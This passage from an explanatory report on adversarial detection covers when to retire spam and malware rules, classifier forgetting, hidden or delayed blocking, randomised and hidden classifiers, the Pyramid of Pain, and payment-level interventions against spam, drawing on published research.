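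Katz and Livshits say that they can respond in time if an attack reappears. Their evidence is the computing time, which was under 2.5 minutes for 98% of the simulated days and never more than five. The calculation therefore wouldn't delay a response, but an attack that came back just after one update would still have had up to three days before the next. In practice, somebody must also confirm that the new hits are attacks.

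### When to retire a rule

Suppose, as an invented example, that the misspelling rule wrongly blocks two messages a day and each costs the mail service $10 in complaints and lost business, for a total of $7,300 a year. The rule's running cost is too small to matter. If the service deletes the rule and the old spam comes back, cleaning up and writing a new rule will cost $50,000. The choice then depends on one unknown number, the likelihood that the old spam will come back.

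Let p be the chance, over a year, that removing the rule causes a return, meaning damage that the rule would have prevented. Deleting it saves money if

p × $50,000 < $7,300

which is true when p is below 14.6%. At 10% the expected loss from deletion is $5,000, so the service should retire the rule. At 20% it is $10,000, and the service should keep it. A new version of the attack that the old rule would have missed anyway doesn't count towards p.

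The engineers could agree on every dollar figure and still disagree about p, the chance that the attack returns within a year. Deleting the rule and waiting a year would tell them little, because the attack would not return 90% of the time if p is 10% and 80% of the time if p is 20%. Even if they retired fifty similar rules, they would expect five attacks to return if p is 10% and ten if it is 20%, so seven returns would not settle the disagreement.

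An operator can sometimes tell that p is close to zero without running an experiment. For example, once a company has replaced its last router of a particular model, a rule that blocks attacks on that model has nothing left to protect. The operator can't be as sure about a spam rule, because the people who might buy the pills are still there.

### Do old attacks come back?

Attackers do return to old methods. GreyNoise's *A Blindspot in Cyber Defense* (2025) looked at software flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2020 and that attackers were known to have exploited. GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet attacks, runs sensors around the world that record attempts to break in. It sorted the flaws by how often the sensors saw attackers try them from November 2024 to March 2025:

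| GreyNoise's name | Pattern of attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eternal | Constant | Apache Struts, 2017 |
| Utility | Frequent, with occasional breaks | F5 BIG-IP, 2020 |
| Periodic | Bursts at irregular intervals | Atlassian Confluence, 2019 |
| Black Swan | Long silence, then a brief return | Cisco IOS XE, 2018 |

GreyNoise counts all but the first group as resurgent. Most of the periodic flaws drew attacks of similar size and frequency, so the company suspected that the same operators or a few similar botnets were behind them. If so, one operator could bring back several old attacks at once by starting a campaign.

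Five months is a short time for observing long gaps between attacks, and some of the attacks resumed very quickly. GreyNoise's examples of resurgence include attacks on Linksys routers that stopped for four days, too short a pause to count as abandonment, and then rose sharply for three days. The company also points to flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication, but a late first use isn't a resurgence. GreyNoise has a commercial interest in the subject, since its recommendations include the kind of real-time data it sells.

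Vermeer and colleagues found similar surprises when they examined 50 of the 672 rules responsible for most of the alerts in their study. Of the 50, 28% had been quiet until a single event made them fire up to thousands of times in a day. The sample came only from rules with many alerts, so the 28% can't be applied to silent rules in general. Some of the events may also have been first appearances, or breaches of a client's own network policy.

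None of these sources links an attack's return to the removal of a rule. The flaws GreyNoise reported remain open to attack because many owners never fixed their equipment, regardless of detection rules. Defenders remove so few rules that there have been few cases in which a removal could have led an attack to return, and fewer still in which anyone was watching. The evidence supports a p above zero for many old attacks, but it can't distinguish 10% from 20%.

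### Classifiers that forget

A trained classifier can lose an old defence without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas a signature stays until someone decides to delete it. If this year's training examples contain no V1agra messages, a version of the classifier that lets them through scores as well as one that blocks them, so the next update may change how the classifier treats them. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. This happened to the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game each time its operator trained it on only the latest mail.

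*MADAR* (2025), a study of malware classifiers, warns that attackers can exploit a classifier's forgetting by going back to older malware, which it calls a retrograde malware attack. The attacker needs no new program, so switching takes almost no work beyond finding out, or guessing, which old malware the classifier has forgotten.

Companies could easily avoid forgetting if they could train every new version of a detector on everything they had ever collected. *MalCL* (2025) describes four options for antivirus companies that can't keep up with the volume. They can drop old samples and risk a resurgence of old malware, ignore some new samples and miss the latest kinds, retrain less often and lose accuracy, or pay for constant retraining.

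Researchers have proposed remedies that need fewer resources. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) divides them into three types. *Replay* mixes a small store of old samples, or artificial ones that imitate them, into the new training data. *Regularisation* discourages changes to what the classifier has already learned, and needs no stored samples. *Parameter isolation* reserves different parts of the model for different batches of data.

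*MADAR* replays a varied selection of old samples, because malware differs greatly even within one family. A random handful from a large family might all be near-copies and teach the classifier nothing about the rest. *MalCL* trains a second model to generate the artificial samples. This avoids storing the originals, but how well it works depends on how closely the artificial samples resemble them.

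A company that keeps a few hundred samples of each old attack can also use them to test updates. If the current version detects 95% of the old samples and the next one detects 60%, staff learn of the loss before release and can decide whether it matters, as they would for a signature. The test takes much less work than retraining on everything. It can't show whether attackers would use the old malware again, so the company still has to guess p.

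### Deleting, archiving and setting expiry dates

An operator can take a rule out of use without deleting it, and restore it if the attack returns. ClamAV's developers, who had been adding signatures since 2002, announced in November 2025 that they would do this with signatures that had lost their relevance (ClamAV, 2025). They judged relevance by matches over an extended period in their own data and their partners'. Their main reason was the rising cost of distributing the database, and they also expected the scanner to need up to 25% less memory. They reported that by 18 December the two main files had shrunk from 163 MB and 62 MB to about 85 MB and 22 MB.

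ClamAV's developers promised to restore retired signatures if attackers started to reuse old malware. In *ClamAV Signature Retirement Announcement*, posted to the project's mailing list, Bell (2025) added that they were working on a sustainable way to provide the retired signatures and intended to put signatures retired later in the same separate database.

Looking for matches in many sources is safer than relying on one log, because malware that has merely moved to other victims will probably still turn up somewhere. It gives no more evidence about deterrence than a single log does. But D is probably small for most of these signatures, since other antivirus products may still detect the same files and malware authors have to get past those too. One drawback of a public archive is that it gives attackers a list of malware that the standard scanner no longer recognises.

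How much an archive helps depends on how quickly the damage builds up. Suppose the $50,000 in the earlier example is spread evenly over ten days, three for the mail service to notice the spam and seven to write and test a new rule. An archived rule eliminates the seven days. A rule still running on 10% of the mail also lets staff notice the return on the first day and restore the full rule that evening. These are the expected yearly costs, leaving out any false positives after the rule is back:

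| Choice | False positives per year | Loss if the attack returns | Expected cost at p = 10% | Expected cost at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $7,300 | $0 | $7,300 | $7,300 |
| Delete | $0 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Archive | $0 | $15,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Run on 10% | $730 | $4,500 | $1,180 | $1,630 |

Sampling and archiving are both much cheaper than keeping or deleting the rule, at either value of p. So the engineers could stop arguing about p and work on making sure they can restore the rule in a day.

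That changes if the first successful attack does all the damage, as when an intruder copies a customer database. Restoring an archived rule is then too late, so archiving it is no better than deleting it. Running the rule on 10% of the traffic would still let through 90% of attacks, and at p = 20% it would cost $9,730 a year, compared with $7,300 for running it on all traffic.

A rule without an expiry date usually stays in place because hardly anybody argues for removing it. Setting a date, as in GitHub's new policy, means the rule lapses unless somebody argues for keeping it. Expiry dates suit emergency rules, which staff write in a hurry and make broad on purpose. They are riskier for rules that work mainly by deterrence, because at review there will be no hits to justify keeping them. An operator can reduce this risk by moving expired rules to an archive or running them at a low sampling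 rate.

Operators can also cut false positives by narrowing a rule. In April 2016 a user complained that a Snort signature kept flagging ordinary mail traffic on a particular port, the number that identifies which service a connection is for. The maintainers excluded that port two days later, which removed most of the false positives the user had complained about and left the rule in force everywhere else. Narrowing can go too far, though. Long and Evans found that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternated between changes that reduced false positives and changes that widened coverage again.

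## Can defenders gain by hiding or delaying detection?

An attacker who sees his messages blocked knows he has to change something. Defenders can keep him uncertain through silent detection, which means hiding or delaying the block.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the fight against phishing and spam on Facebook as a cycle of four phases. During *attack*, nobody has recognised the new pattern. During *detection*, the defenders know about it but are still training a model or listing the addresses to block. During *defence*, the block works and the attacker hasn't noticed it. During *mutation*, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it. Once he finds one, the cycle starts again. Users suffer in the first two phases, so the defender wants to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

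Defenders can lengthen the defence phase by hiding a block. If they postpone the block instead, they lengthen the detection phase, when users are still exposed, hoping that the attacker will then need much longer to find a new attack pattern.

### The price of waiting

In an invented example, an attack does harm for two days, and then a block stops it for three days while the attacker looks for a new pattern. Two days in five are harmful, or 40%. Now suppose the defender waits four more days before blocking, so that the attacker can't easily tell what gave him away. Whether this helps depends on how long the confusion lasts:

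| | Days of attack | Quiet days | Share of days with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block promptly | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Wait, and the attacker needs 15 days | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| Wait, and the attacker needs 9 days | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Wait, and the attacker needs 6 days | 6 | 6 | 50% |

In the last row the delay doubles the quiet time and still leaves users worse off. If A is the number of attack days with a prompt block, Q the number of quiet days and D the delay, the quiet time has to grow to more than

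Q × (A + D) / A

which is 3 × 6 / 2 = 9 days here. A defender who could have blocked after half a day would need 27 quiet days to justify the same delay, so waiting is least attractive to those who can react fastest.

The table also treats every day of attack as equally harmful, which is wrong for attacks that spread. Stein and colleagues show a graph of a phishing campaign that began with a few hijacked accounts. Some recipients gave away their passwords, the phisher used their accounts to send more messages, and the volume grew until the system detected the attack in the eighth hour. If an attack sends 100 messages on its first day and doubles daily, it sends 300 in two days but 6,300 in six. The four-day delay then helps the defender only if the attacker needs more than 99 days to recover. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects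 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

### Blocks that the sender can't see

Facebook also hid some blocks. A suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but nobody else could. This protects users immediately and wastes the phisher's time, and it harms legitimate users only if the classifier is wrong.

How long a defender can hide detection depends on how the attacker checks his results. He can send a message to a second account of his own and see whether it arrives. Stein and colleagues call such tests attack canaries and recommend subverting them. To do that, the service has to deliver the message to the attacker's test account and withhold it from everyone else, so it must know which recipients belong to him. If it mistakes a real user for one of his accounts, that user receives the phishing message.

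An attacker can also detect a silent block by watching his takings. A small-scale pill spammer who rarely makes a sale would need months to notice, but a phisher who normally steals ten passwords an hour would know after one hour without any. Silent restriction therefore gives defenders the most time against attackers who earn rarely and the least against those who do damage quickly.

Stein and colleagues present this as a design principle but don't measure how much time it gained. Facebook's system could withhold a response from a small group of users and compare them with the rest to check how well a classifier was working. A service could adapt this method to measure the time gained by hiding its blocks from half of all new campaigns, blocking the other half openly, and counting the days until each campaign changed its pattern. It would have to assign whole campaigns to each group rather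 than single accounts, because an attacker with accounts in both groups would learn from the open blocks.

### Banning cheaters in waves

Makers of online games often delay bans on purpose. Their anti-cheat software detects a cheating program on a player's computer and flags the account, but the company bans the flagged accounts together, sometimes weeks later.

Delayed bans are aimed mainly at the seller of the cheat, who needs to know which part of his program was detected. Imagine that the program has 64 components and the anti-cheat software recognises one of them. If bans came within an hour, he could run half of the components on a test account, see whether the company banned it, and keep halving the group that contains the detected component. He would find it within six hours. With monthly ban waves, the same six tests would take half a year.

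A careful seller can avoid most of that wait by running six accounts at once, each with a different half of the components. If each component appears on a different combination of accounts, the pattern of bans from a single wave identifies the detected one, so the test takes one month. Waves also hurt him because customers keep buying the detected version until the wave, then lose their accounts on the same day and want refunds.

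Meanwhile, honest players have to put up with cheaters. If 2% of players cheat, about 18% of ten-player matches include at least one cheater. This is annoying and may drive players away, but the harm is fairly steady from day to day and nobody loses their savings. Delay therefore suits games better than phishing. The argument for banning in waves rests mostly on this kind of reasoning. A company could test it by banning promptly in one region and in waves in another, provided that cheaters in the two regions bought their cheats from different sellers.

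### Decoys

Defenders can study an attack without exposing anyone to it if the attacker strikes a decoy, also called a honeypot. Bruce Guenter's spam archive, for example, was collected through trap addresses. Sethi and colleagues mention researchers who ran automated, human-like profiles on MySpace and Twitter and collected information about the spammers who approached them. An operator can watch a decoy for as long as he likes, since there is no victim to protect. But if real users are receiving the same attack, they remain exposed while he waits.

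Decoys work best against attackers who target everybody. If 1% of a service's accounts are decoys, a spammer who contacts 1,000 accounts at random has about a 0.004% chance of missing every decoy. An attacker who contacts only 20 has an 82% chance of missing them, and one who studies the targets first may recognise a decoy because it has no real friends. Blocking the attack on real accounts can still alert the attacker, so decoys shorten the attack phase but do little to lengthen the mutation phase.

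### Randomised classifiers

An attacker who sees enough of a filter's decisions can use them to train a copy and then test his messages on it. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently copy it as closely as he wants. They then asked whether the defender gains by choosing between two classifiers at random for each input.

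Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates of the two classifiers, with the second at least as good as the first, and let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the defender uses the first with probability p, then

attacker's copying error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

defender's own error = pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂

The defender wants the first number high and the second low, and gives them weights β and 1 − β. As p rises from 0 to ½, the benefit and the cost both grow in proportion to p, so if any randomising is worthwhile, going all the way to ½ is best. Beyond ½ both numbers get worse. The defender should therefore use each classifier half the time if

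βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and should use only the better one if the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 5% and 3% and disagree on 6% of inputs. Choosing between them at random with equal probability raises the defender's own error rate from 3% to 4%, and the attacker's best copy is wrong 3% of the time. Randomising is worthwhile if the defender gives equal weight to their own errors and the attacker's, but not if they weight their own four times as heavily.

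A copy of the filter that is right 97% of the time is still good enough for most attackers. Using more accurate classifiers doesn't help, because two classifiers that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. Vorobeychik and Li saw this when they split the features of Enron emails between two classifiers. Randomising between the two made the filter harder to copy when they had little training data, but the advantage shrank as the data grew and the classifiers became more alike.

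In models of the attacks themselves, the best defence depended on the attacker's aim. Choosing between the classifiers with equal probability was best against targeted attacks, while using only the better classifier was usually best against indiscriminate ones. Most spammers are closer to indiscriminate attackers, because they can use any wording that gets through.

Randomising the cut-off may be more useful. Using error rates from a network intrusion detection system, Lisý and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that doing so would force a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and would substantially lower the defender's expected costs. As with the bank that varies its theft limit, the attacker doesn't know exactly what level to stay below.

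Attackers can overcome some kinds of randomness by repeating their tests. Sethi and colleagues tested a filter that accepted an input with a probability equal to its confidence that the input was legitimate. Against a simulated attacker who trusted every answer, this cut the success rate of attacks by about 23% on average over five datasets. A second attacker recovered most of that loss by submitting each test five times and keeping only the inputs that the filter accepted every time. An input that the filter accepts 80% of the time passes all five tests only 33% of the time, but one that it accepts 99% of the time passes 95% of the time, so repetition selects the inputs least likely to be rejected. It also requires five times as many tests, which matters only if the service limits or notices them. The randomness would also affect honest users, because a slightly odd but legitimate message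 would be rejected on one day and accepted on the next.

### Rotating classifiers

A filter can vary its behaviour more by switching between classifiers that check different things. *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (Colbaugh, Glass and Zage, 2013) describes a defence that divides the features at random into groups, trains one classifier on each group, and keeps changing which classifier is active. If one classifier checks wording, another checks links and a third checks sending machines, a spammer who has beaten only the first gets through about a third of the time.

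Vorobeychik and Li prove, within their model, that the defender should switch between classifiers at random, with equal probability, if the attacker adapts well or if all the classifiers are equally good. Near those conditions, the same schedule is still nearly optimal. They consider the assumptions in earlier work by Colbaugh and Glass too restrictive, and when one classifier is clearly better, their own result can favour using it all the time.

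The empirical evidence is favourable but limited. In *Predictability-oriented defense against adaptive adversaries* (2012), Colbaugh and Glass set out the general approach of making defences harder to anticipate. In *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (2013), they reported two case studies in which a rotating defence outperformed standard fixed ones. The slides show tests on spam and malware. A fixed classifier under strong attack is easy to beat, so comparing rotation with a classifier that is retrained promptly would be more informative.

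Rotation also means each decision uses only some of the evidence. Sethi and Kantardzic measured the resulting loss of accuracy on five security datasets by splitting the features between two classifiers and recording the accuracy of the worse one. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on one spam dataset, but from 96.3% to 92.1% on phishing pages, which more than doubles the errors. A defender would have to accept this lower accuracy even on days without an attack.

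### Keeping a second classifier hidden

Sethi and Kantardzic use the split differently. A visible classifier makes every decision, while a hidden one only monitors. The hidden classifier's features don't affect the answers an attacker receives, so he can't learn their importance by testing.

Their example uses two features that are both 1 in legitimate inputs and both 0 in attacks. If the filter checks both, an attacker who learns to beat it will send (1, 1), which is identical to a legitimate input, and no retraining on those features can separate the two. If the visible classifier checks only the first feature, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) get through, and the attacker has no way to know that (1, 1) is safer. When he sends (1, 0), the visible classifier accepts it but the hidden one flags it.

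To build the pair, the program ranks all the features by how well they distinguish attacks from legitimate inputs and deals them out in turn, so that both classifiers get some good ones. It then tracks how often the two disagree:

PDₜ = λ × PDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × disagreement on input t

where disagreement is 1 or 0, and λ is just below 1, so that older inputs gradually lose weight. If PD moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the program asks people to label a batch of new inputs. If the visible classifier's accuracy on that batch has dropped far enough, both classifiers retrain on it.

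Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and harmless web pages, and images of the digits 0 and 8, with one digit standing in for attacks. Half the inputs were malicious. Their simulated attacker probed the visible classifier, discarded the attacks it was least sure of, then launched a campaign. In the longer test, it did this five times, starting afresh after each defence. The table gives accuracy over the whole run.

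| Dataset | Never updated | Alarm based on the visible classifier's doubts | Hidden classifier, same split | Hidden classifier, new split after each attack | Every label known at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55% | 55% | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Mouse movements | 55% | 55% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Phishing pages | 51% | 62% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits | 53% | 73% | 91% | 94% | 95% |

The classifier without updates was close to useless, since one that let through every attack from the first campaign onwards would score about 55%. The alarm in the next column relies on inputs that the visible classifier classifies with low confidence, and it missed most campaigns because the attacker had removed those inputs. The hidden classifier came within a few points of the ideal case on three of the four datasets, and people had to label only 5% to 7% of the inputs.

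Keeping the same split led to one or two false alarms on three of the datasets. Drawing a new split avoided these and raised accuracy by about two points, but it moves some hidden features into the visible classifier. An attacker who remembers earlier rounds could gradually work out all the hidden features. The simulated attacker had no such memory, so the test favours new splits. Sethi and Kantardzic advise keeping the old split for as long as it works.

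In runs with one attack, hiding a tenth of the features was at least as accurate as hiding half, but it caused extra alarms on the phishing and digit data. The researchers suggest hiding between a quarter and a half of the important features.

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, so examples for retraining are harder to collect. Inputs on which the classifiers disagree can help find them, acting as a decoy inside the data. On artificial data with 5% attacks, the researchers allowed only 25 labels after each alarm. When they chose the 25 inputs at random, 4% were attacks and the F1 score over the run was 0.66. When they chose up to half of them from the disagreements, 48% were attacks and F1 rose to 0.84.

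The hidden classifier can reveal that an attack is under way, but it can't be relied on to block it. In related experiments by Sethi and colleagues, about 99% of the simulated attacks got past the visible classifier, whether it used all of the features or only half of them, with the rest hidden. A classifier trained on the hidden half would have caught 68% of those attacks on the digit data, 53% on the phishing data and 35% on the mouse data. These rates are high enough to reveal a campaign if the two classifiers normally agree, but most of the mouse attacks would still get through.

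If the defender also blocked the disputed inputs, the hidden features would start to affect the answers, and the attacker could learn them. So the defender has to let the attack continue while people label a batch of inputs, which was 500 in the shorter runs. The invented mail service, with 10,000 messages a day, would take 72 minutes to collect that many. One employee reading two a minute would need about four more hours to label them, whereas the simulation supplied the labels instantly. An attack that lasts days might justify this delay, but one that spreads within hours might not.

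The results also assume that the attacker learns only by testing. An attacker who hijacks a real user's account, or copies a genuine message and changes only the link, may get many of the hidden features right without knowing that they matter. The secret can also leak through former employees or stolen code. Sethi and colleagues argue that their method respects Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, because the attacker may know every feature and is misled only about which ones matter. That holds if the attacker knows the method but not the current split. If the split leaks, the defender can replace it like a stolen password, but there are far fewer good splits than passwords.

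### Users who are never told

Silent restriction is harmless only when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, a person's message to a friend disappears, the sender believes it arrived, and neither of them knows to complain. The operator then misses the complaints that would reveal the error. GitHub found its leftover emergency rules because visitors saw an error message and protested. If the rules had shown those visitors an empty page instead, the false positives might have continued for years.

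Some real users who break the rules would also stop if they were told what they were doing wrong. Many real Facebook users sent friend requests to strangers without realising that this was unwelcome, and Stein and colleagues report that explaining the problem substantially improved their behaviour. Hiding the restriction from these users would have meant giving up the easiest remedy.

European Union law now limits how much a service can hide. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give specific reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must do so by the day the restriction begins, and the Act's preamble mentions shadow banning by name. The requirement exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much ordinary spam. A person whom the classifier mistakes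 for a spammer can also go without notice, because the company believes the exemption applies.

The duty begins when a company imposes a restriction. Under the Act's wording, a game company can probably still identify a cheater's account and wait a month to ban it, because it restricts nothing in the meantime. The law therefore leaves less room for hidden blocks that protect other users than for delayed bans, even though the delay exposes those users to harm.

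Randomised, rotating and hidden classifiers are easier to combine with notifying users, because they conceal the reason for a decision but not the decision itself. A service can tell a user that it blocked his message as phishing and let him appeal, without revealing whether the wording, the link or the sending machine triggered the block.

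## Which countermeasures last because the pattern is costly to change?

A hidden block works until the attacker notices it. A defender can instead target something the attacker can't easily replace, so that noticing the block helps him little. In the switching inequality, this means raising K until switching to a new pattern is no longer worthwhile.

### Bianco's Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), David Bianco, who ran attack detection for a very large company, ranked the things a defender can recognise by how much losing them hurts an attacker. He published it shortly after the security company Mandiant reported on a hacking group that it linked to China's army. Defenders were blocking the domain names in the report, but Bianco thought they were neglecting a more useful appendix, which described how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

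| Level, from the bottom up | Example | What the attacker has to do after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The numerical address of a server | Connect through another machine |
| Domain names | evil.net | Register another name and wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
| Network and host artefacts | A misspelled browser name in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
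| Tools | A program that cracks passwords | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Logging in with stolen credentials copied from a computer's memory | Learn another way of working |

An attacker who lost many of his working methods at once would have to start from scratch or give up, and Bianco guessed that giving up would look attractive. Bianco's 2014 slides, also titled *The Pyramid of Pain*, include a story about the tools level. For more than a year, a security team kept encountering the same program. The attackers could easily swap its network front end to change how it communicated. Eventually the team realised that the back end, which never changed, sent the signal that kept the connection open, and a rule for that signal caught the program reliably.

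Bianco, a practitioner, based the Pyramid's ranking on experience and examples, not measurements. Later estimates of how fast attackers replace blocked files and servers are consistent with its lower levels. But a pattern low on the Pyramid can still last. For example, SpamAssassin was still catching an odd message format a year after the code for the rule that detected it became public.

The differences in difficulty between the levels also change over time. Replacing a tool is mostly programming work, which language models have made easier since 2013, so losing a tool probably sets attackers back less than it did then.

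### Scoring a detection rule

In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by the American non-profit MITRE, turned the Pyramid into a scoring method called Summiting the Pyramid. The score measures a rule's *robustness*, meaning how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering it. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the Sigma rule collection now has a field for these scores. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0* has five levels:

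| Level | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|
| 5 | Something central to the whole technique |
| 4 | Something central to some ways of carrying it out |
| 3 | A tool that was already on the victim's computer |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings along |
| 1 | A value that is easy to change |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense treats the lowest four levels of the Pyramid of Pain, from hashes to artefacts, as values that attackers can easily change. Its score for detections also records where the evidence comes from, such as an application's own log or the kernel, the core of the operating system. This matters because an intruder who works at a deeper level than the sensor may leave no trace in its records.

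Intruders often create a scheduled task in Windows so that their program keeps running after a restart. Suppose a company's rule flags any task named "SysUpdater" because one group used that name. The rule is at level 1, since the group can defeat it by changing the name. If the company rewrites the rule to flag any task created with schtasks.exe, a program that comes with Windows, the rule moves to level 3, because the intruder now has to create the task another way, such as through PowerShell, another Windows tool. A third version, which flags the entries that a scheduled task leaves in the Windows registry whichever tool created it, would reach level 4 or 5, depending on how many of the possible methods leave those entries.

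The third version would flag all the ordinary installers and updaters that create scheduled tasks, which is a serious drawback. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) scores *precision* separately from robustness because a signal that attackers can hardly avoid may also be common in innocent activity. The company could add a second condition and flag only tasks whose names don't match known software. But an intruder has to get round only one of the two conditions, and he can copy the name of a known updater. That makes the rule about as easy to evade as the first version. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* addresses the false positives by using context, such as other suspicious techniques that occur alongside the first.

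Robust rules can also leave gaps. Feffer counts the distinct ways of carrying out a technique and asks how many of them a company's rules detect. If there are eight ways and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8. Those two rules may be excellent, but an intruder who already knows one of the other six methods can switch to it with almost no effort. Blocking a file hash requires only the file, but to find these gaps, Feffer's team had to build a catalogue of methods from attack descriptions and test scripts, using a language model for much of the sorting.

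The scores are predictions about how well rules will keep working. A good way to test them would be to compare high-scoring and low-scoring Sigma rules of the same age and check which still catch current attacks.

### Tracing spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the resource spammers would find hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion web addresses from spam, and their software visited the domains that accounted for 98% of them. The software grouped the pages by similarity, and the researchers matched the groups selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software to 45 *affiliate programmes*. These businesses supply the online shop and the goods, handle the payments, and pay spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale.

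The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid card for each. Of these, 76 got far enough for the card issuer to identify the bank collecting the money, and only 13 banks were involved. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume.

A supplier that many spammers use is a poor target if they can easily switch to another. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but spammers could buy a new domain for under a dollar and register it elsewhere. Hijacked computers in Asia, which could replace web servers, cost $5 to $10 per thousand. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, was much harder to get because banks and card networks carried out checks that took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who could provide a working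 account in less than five days.

A shop that loses its account can also lose money it has already earned. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), providers of such accounts commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A shop that takes $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back this way. If its bank closed the account after a complaint, the shop might lose all of that, plus about $167,000 in sales during five days without payments. By comparison, a thousand new domains would cost it less than $1,000.

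### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Companies whose products the spammers copied began to use this weakness in late 2011. They bought goods under cover, identified the bank that took the payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years and completed 429 of 676 attempted orders. Most accounts that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days.

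Accounts also went out of use without a known complaint, which allows a comparison. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same programme:

| | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
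| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but they seem to have stopped sales altogether only for software, where one large manufacturer pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011 the operators of one programme told their spammers to stop sending customers until the programme found another bank. Soon afterwards, someone claimed in a forum post that all the software programmes had closed. Among drug sellers, purchases stopped slightly less often after a complaint than without one, although only four accounts were involved. Some purchases may also have failed because the shops had recognised the researchers.

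A fixed list of banks would soon have been out of date, because spammers always needed a bank but not any particular one. By mid-February 2011 the Latvian bank had dropped nearly all such customers, and the sellers used the Azerbaijani one far less after Levchenko and colleagues named it. A large programme that had used the bank in St Kitts later moved to two Chinese banks. A card issuer that blocked payments to these three original banks and never updated its list would probably have missed most of the drug sales a year later. McCoy and colleagues conclude that complaints work best when somebody relentlessly follows up on every programme, so this defence works less well if left alone.

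The sellers also found ways to keep their accounts. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the drug sales had the right one. After Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies in June 2011, sellers began to disguise the sales as cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months of the study nearly 70% had the wrong code. Two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining, which left it with no grounds for further complaints.

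Other programmes tried to keep out undercover buyers by demanding a phone call, an identity document or a prescription, but this hurt their own business. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were completed after his programme began asking new customers for identification. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, so test purchases and efforts to block them were still going on several years later.

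By 2012, software sellers had tried replacing cards with PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success, because they couldn't make their customers switch. Many more people now know how to pay with cryptocurrency, so sellers may depend less on cards today. The measurements leave out a side effect of the pressure on banks. If banks refuse most online pharmacies, lawful ones will find it harder to open an account too.

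### Classifiers that harmless padding can't fool

Trained classifiers can target costly changes too. Dalvi's simulated spammer beat an ordinary filter by adding innocent words to his messages. A *monotonic classifier* rules this out. If f is the malice score and message x′ has all the features of x and perhaps some more, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x)

In a filter that adds up points, this means that no feature may have a negative weight, so adding words like "syntax" and "seminar" can't lower the score. Incer and colleagues (2018) proposed the same restriction for detecting malware. It suits that task well because an author can easily pad a program with harmless code, but removing the harmful code would make the program useless to him.

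The restriction makes a filter less accurate because it can't treat any word as evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose 900 spam messages a day contain the words "Viagra" and "cheap", and 100 messages between hospital staff contain those words and "patient". An ordinary filter can give "patient" a negative weight and sort all 1,000 messages correctly. A monotonic filter can't, because the staff's messages have every feature of the spam plus one more. It must either flag all 1,000, with 100 false positives, or let the 900 spam messages through. It does better only once spammers start adding "patient" to their messages, because the ordinary filter then misses all 900 while the monotonic one performs as before.

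The guarantee covers only additions. A spammer who changes Viagra to V1agra removes a feature, which may lower the score. Replacing words with synonyms, as in Dalvi's game, can also lower it. A malware author can encrypt a program so that its suspicious parts aren't visible until it runs. If a feature is the share of suspicious words in a message, adding a page of harmless text lowers the score even though the feature's weight is positive, so the filter has to count the suspicious words instead.

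A defender could relax the rule when there is evidence that is hard to fake. For example, years of ordinary correspondence between two people could lower a message's spam score, since a spammer can't produce that history quickly. A spammer could still hijack an account that already has such a history.

### Judging the content of an answer

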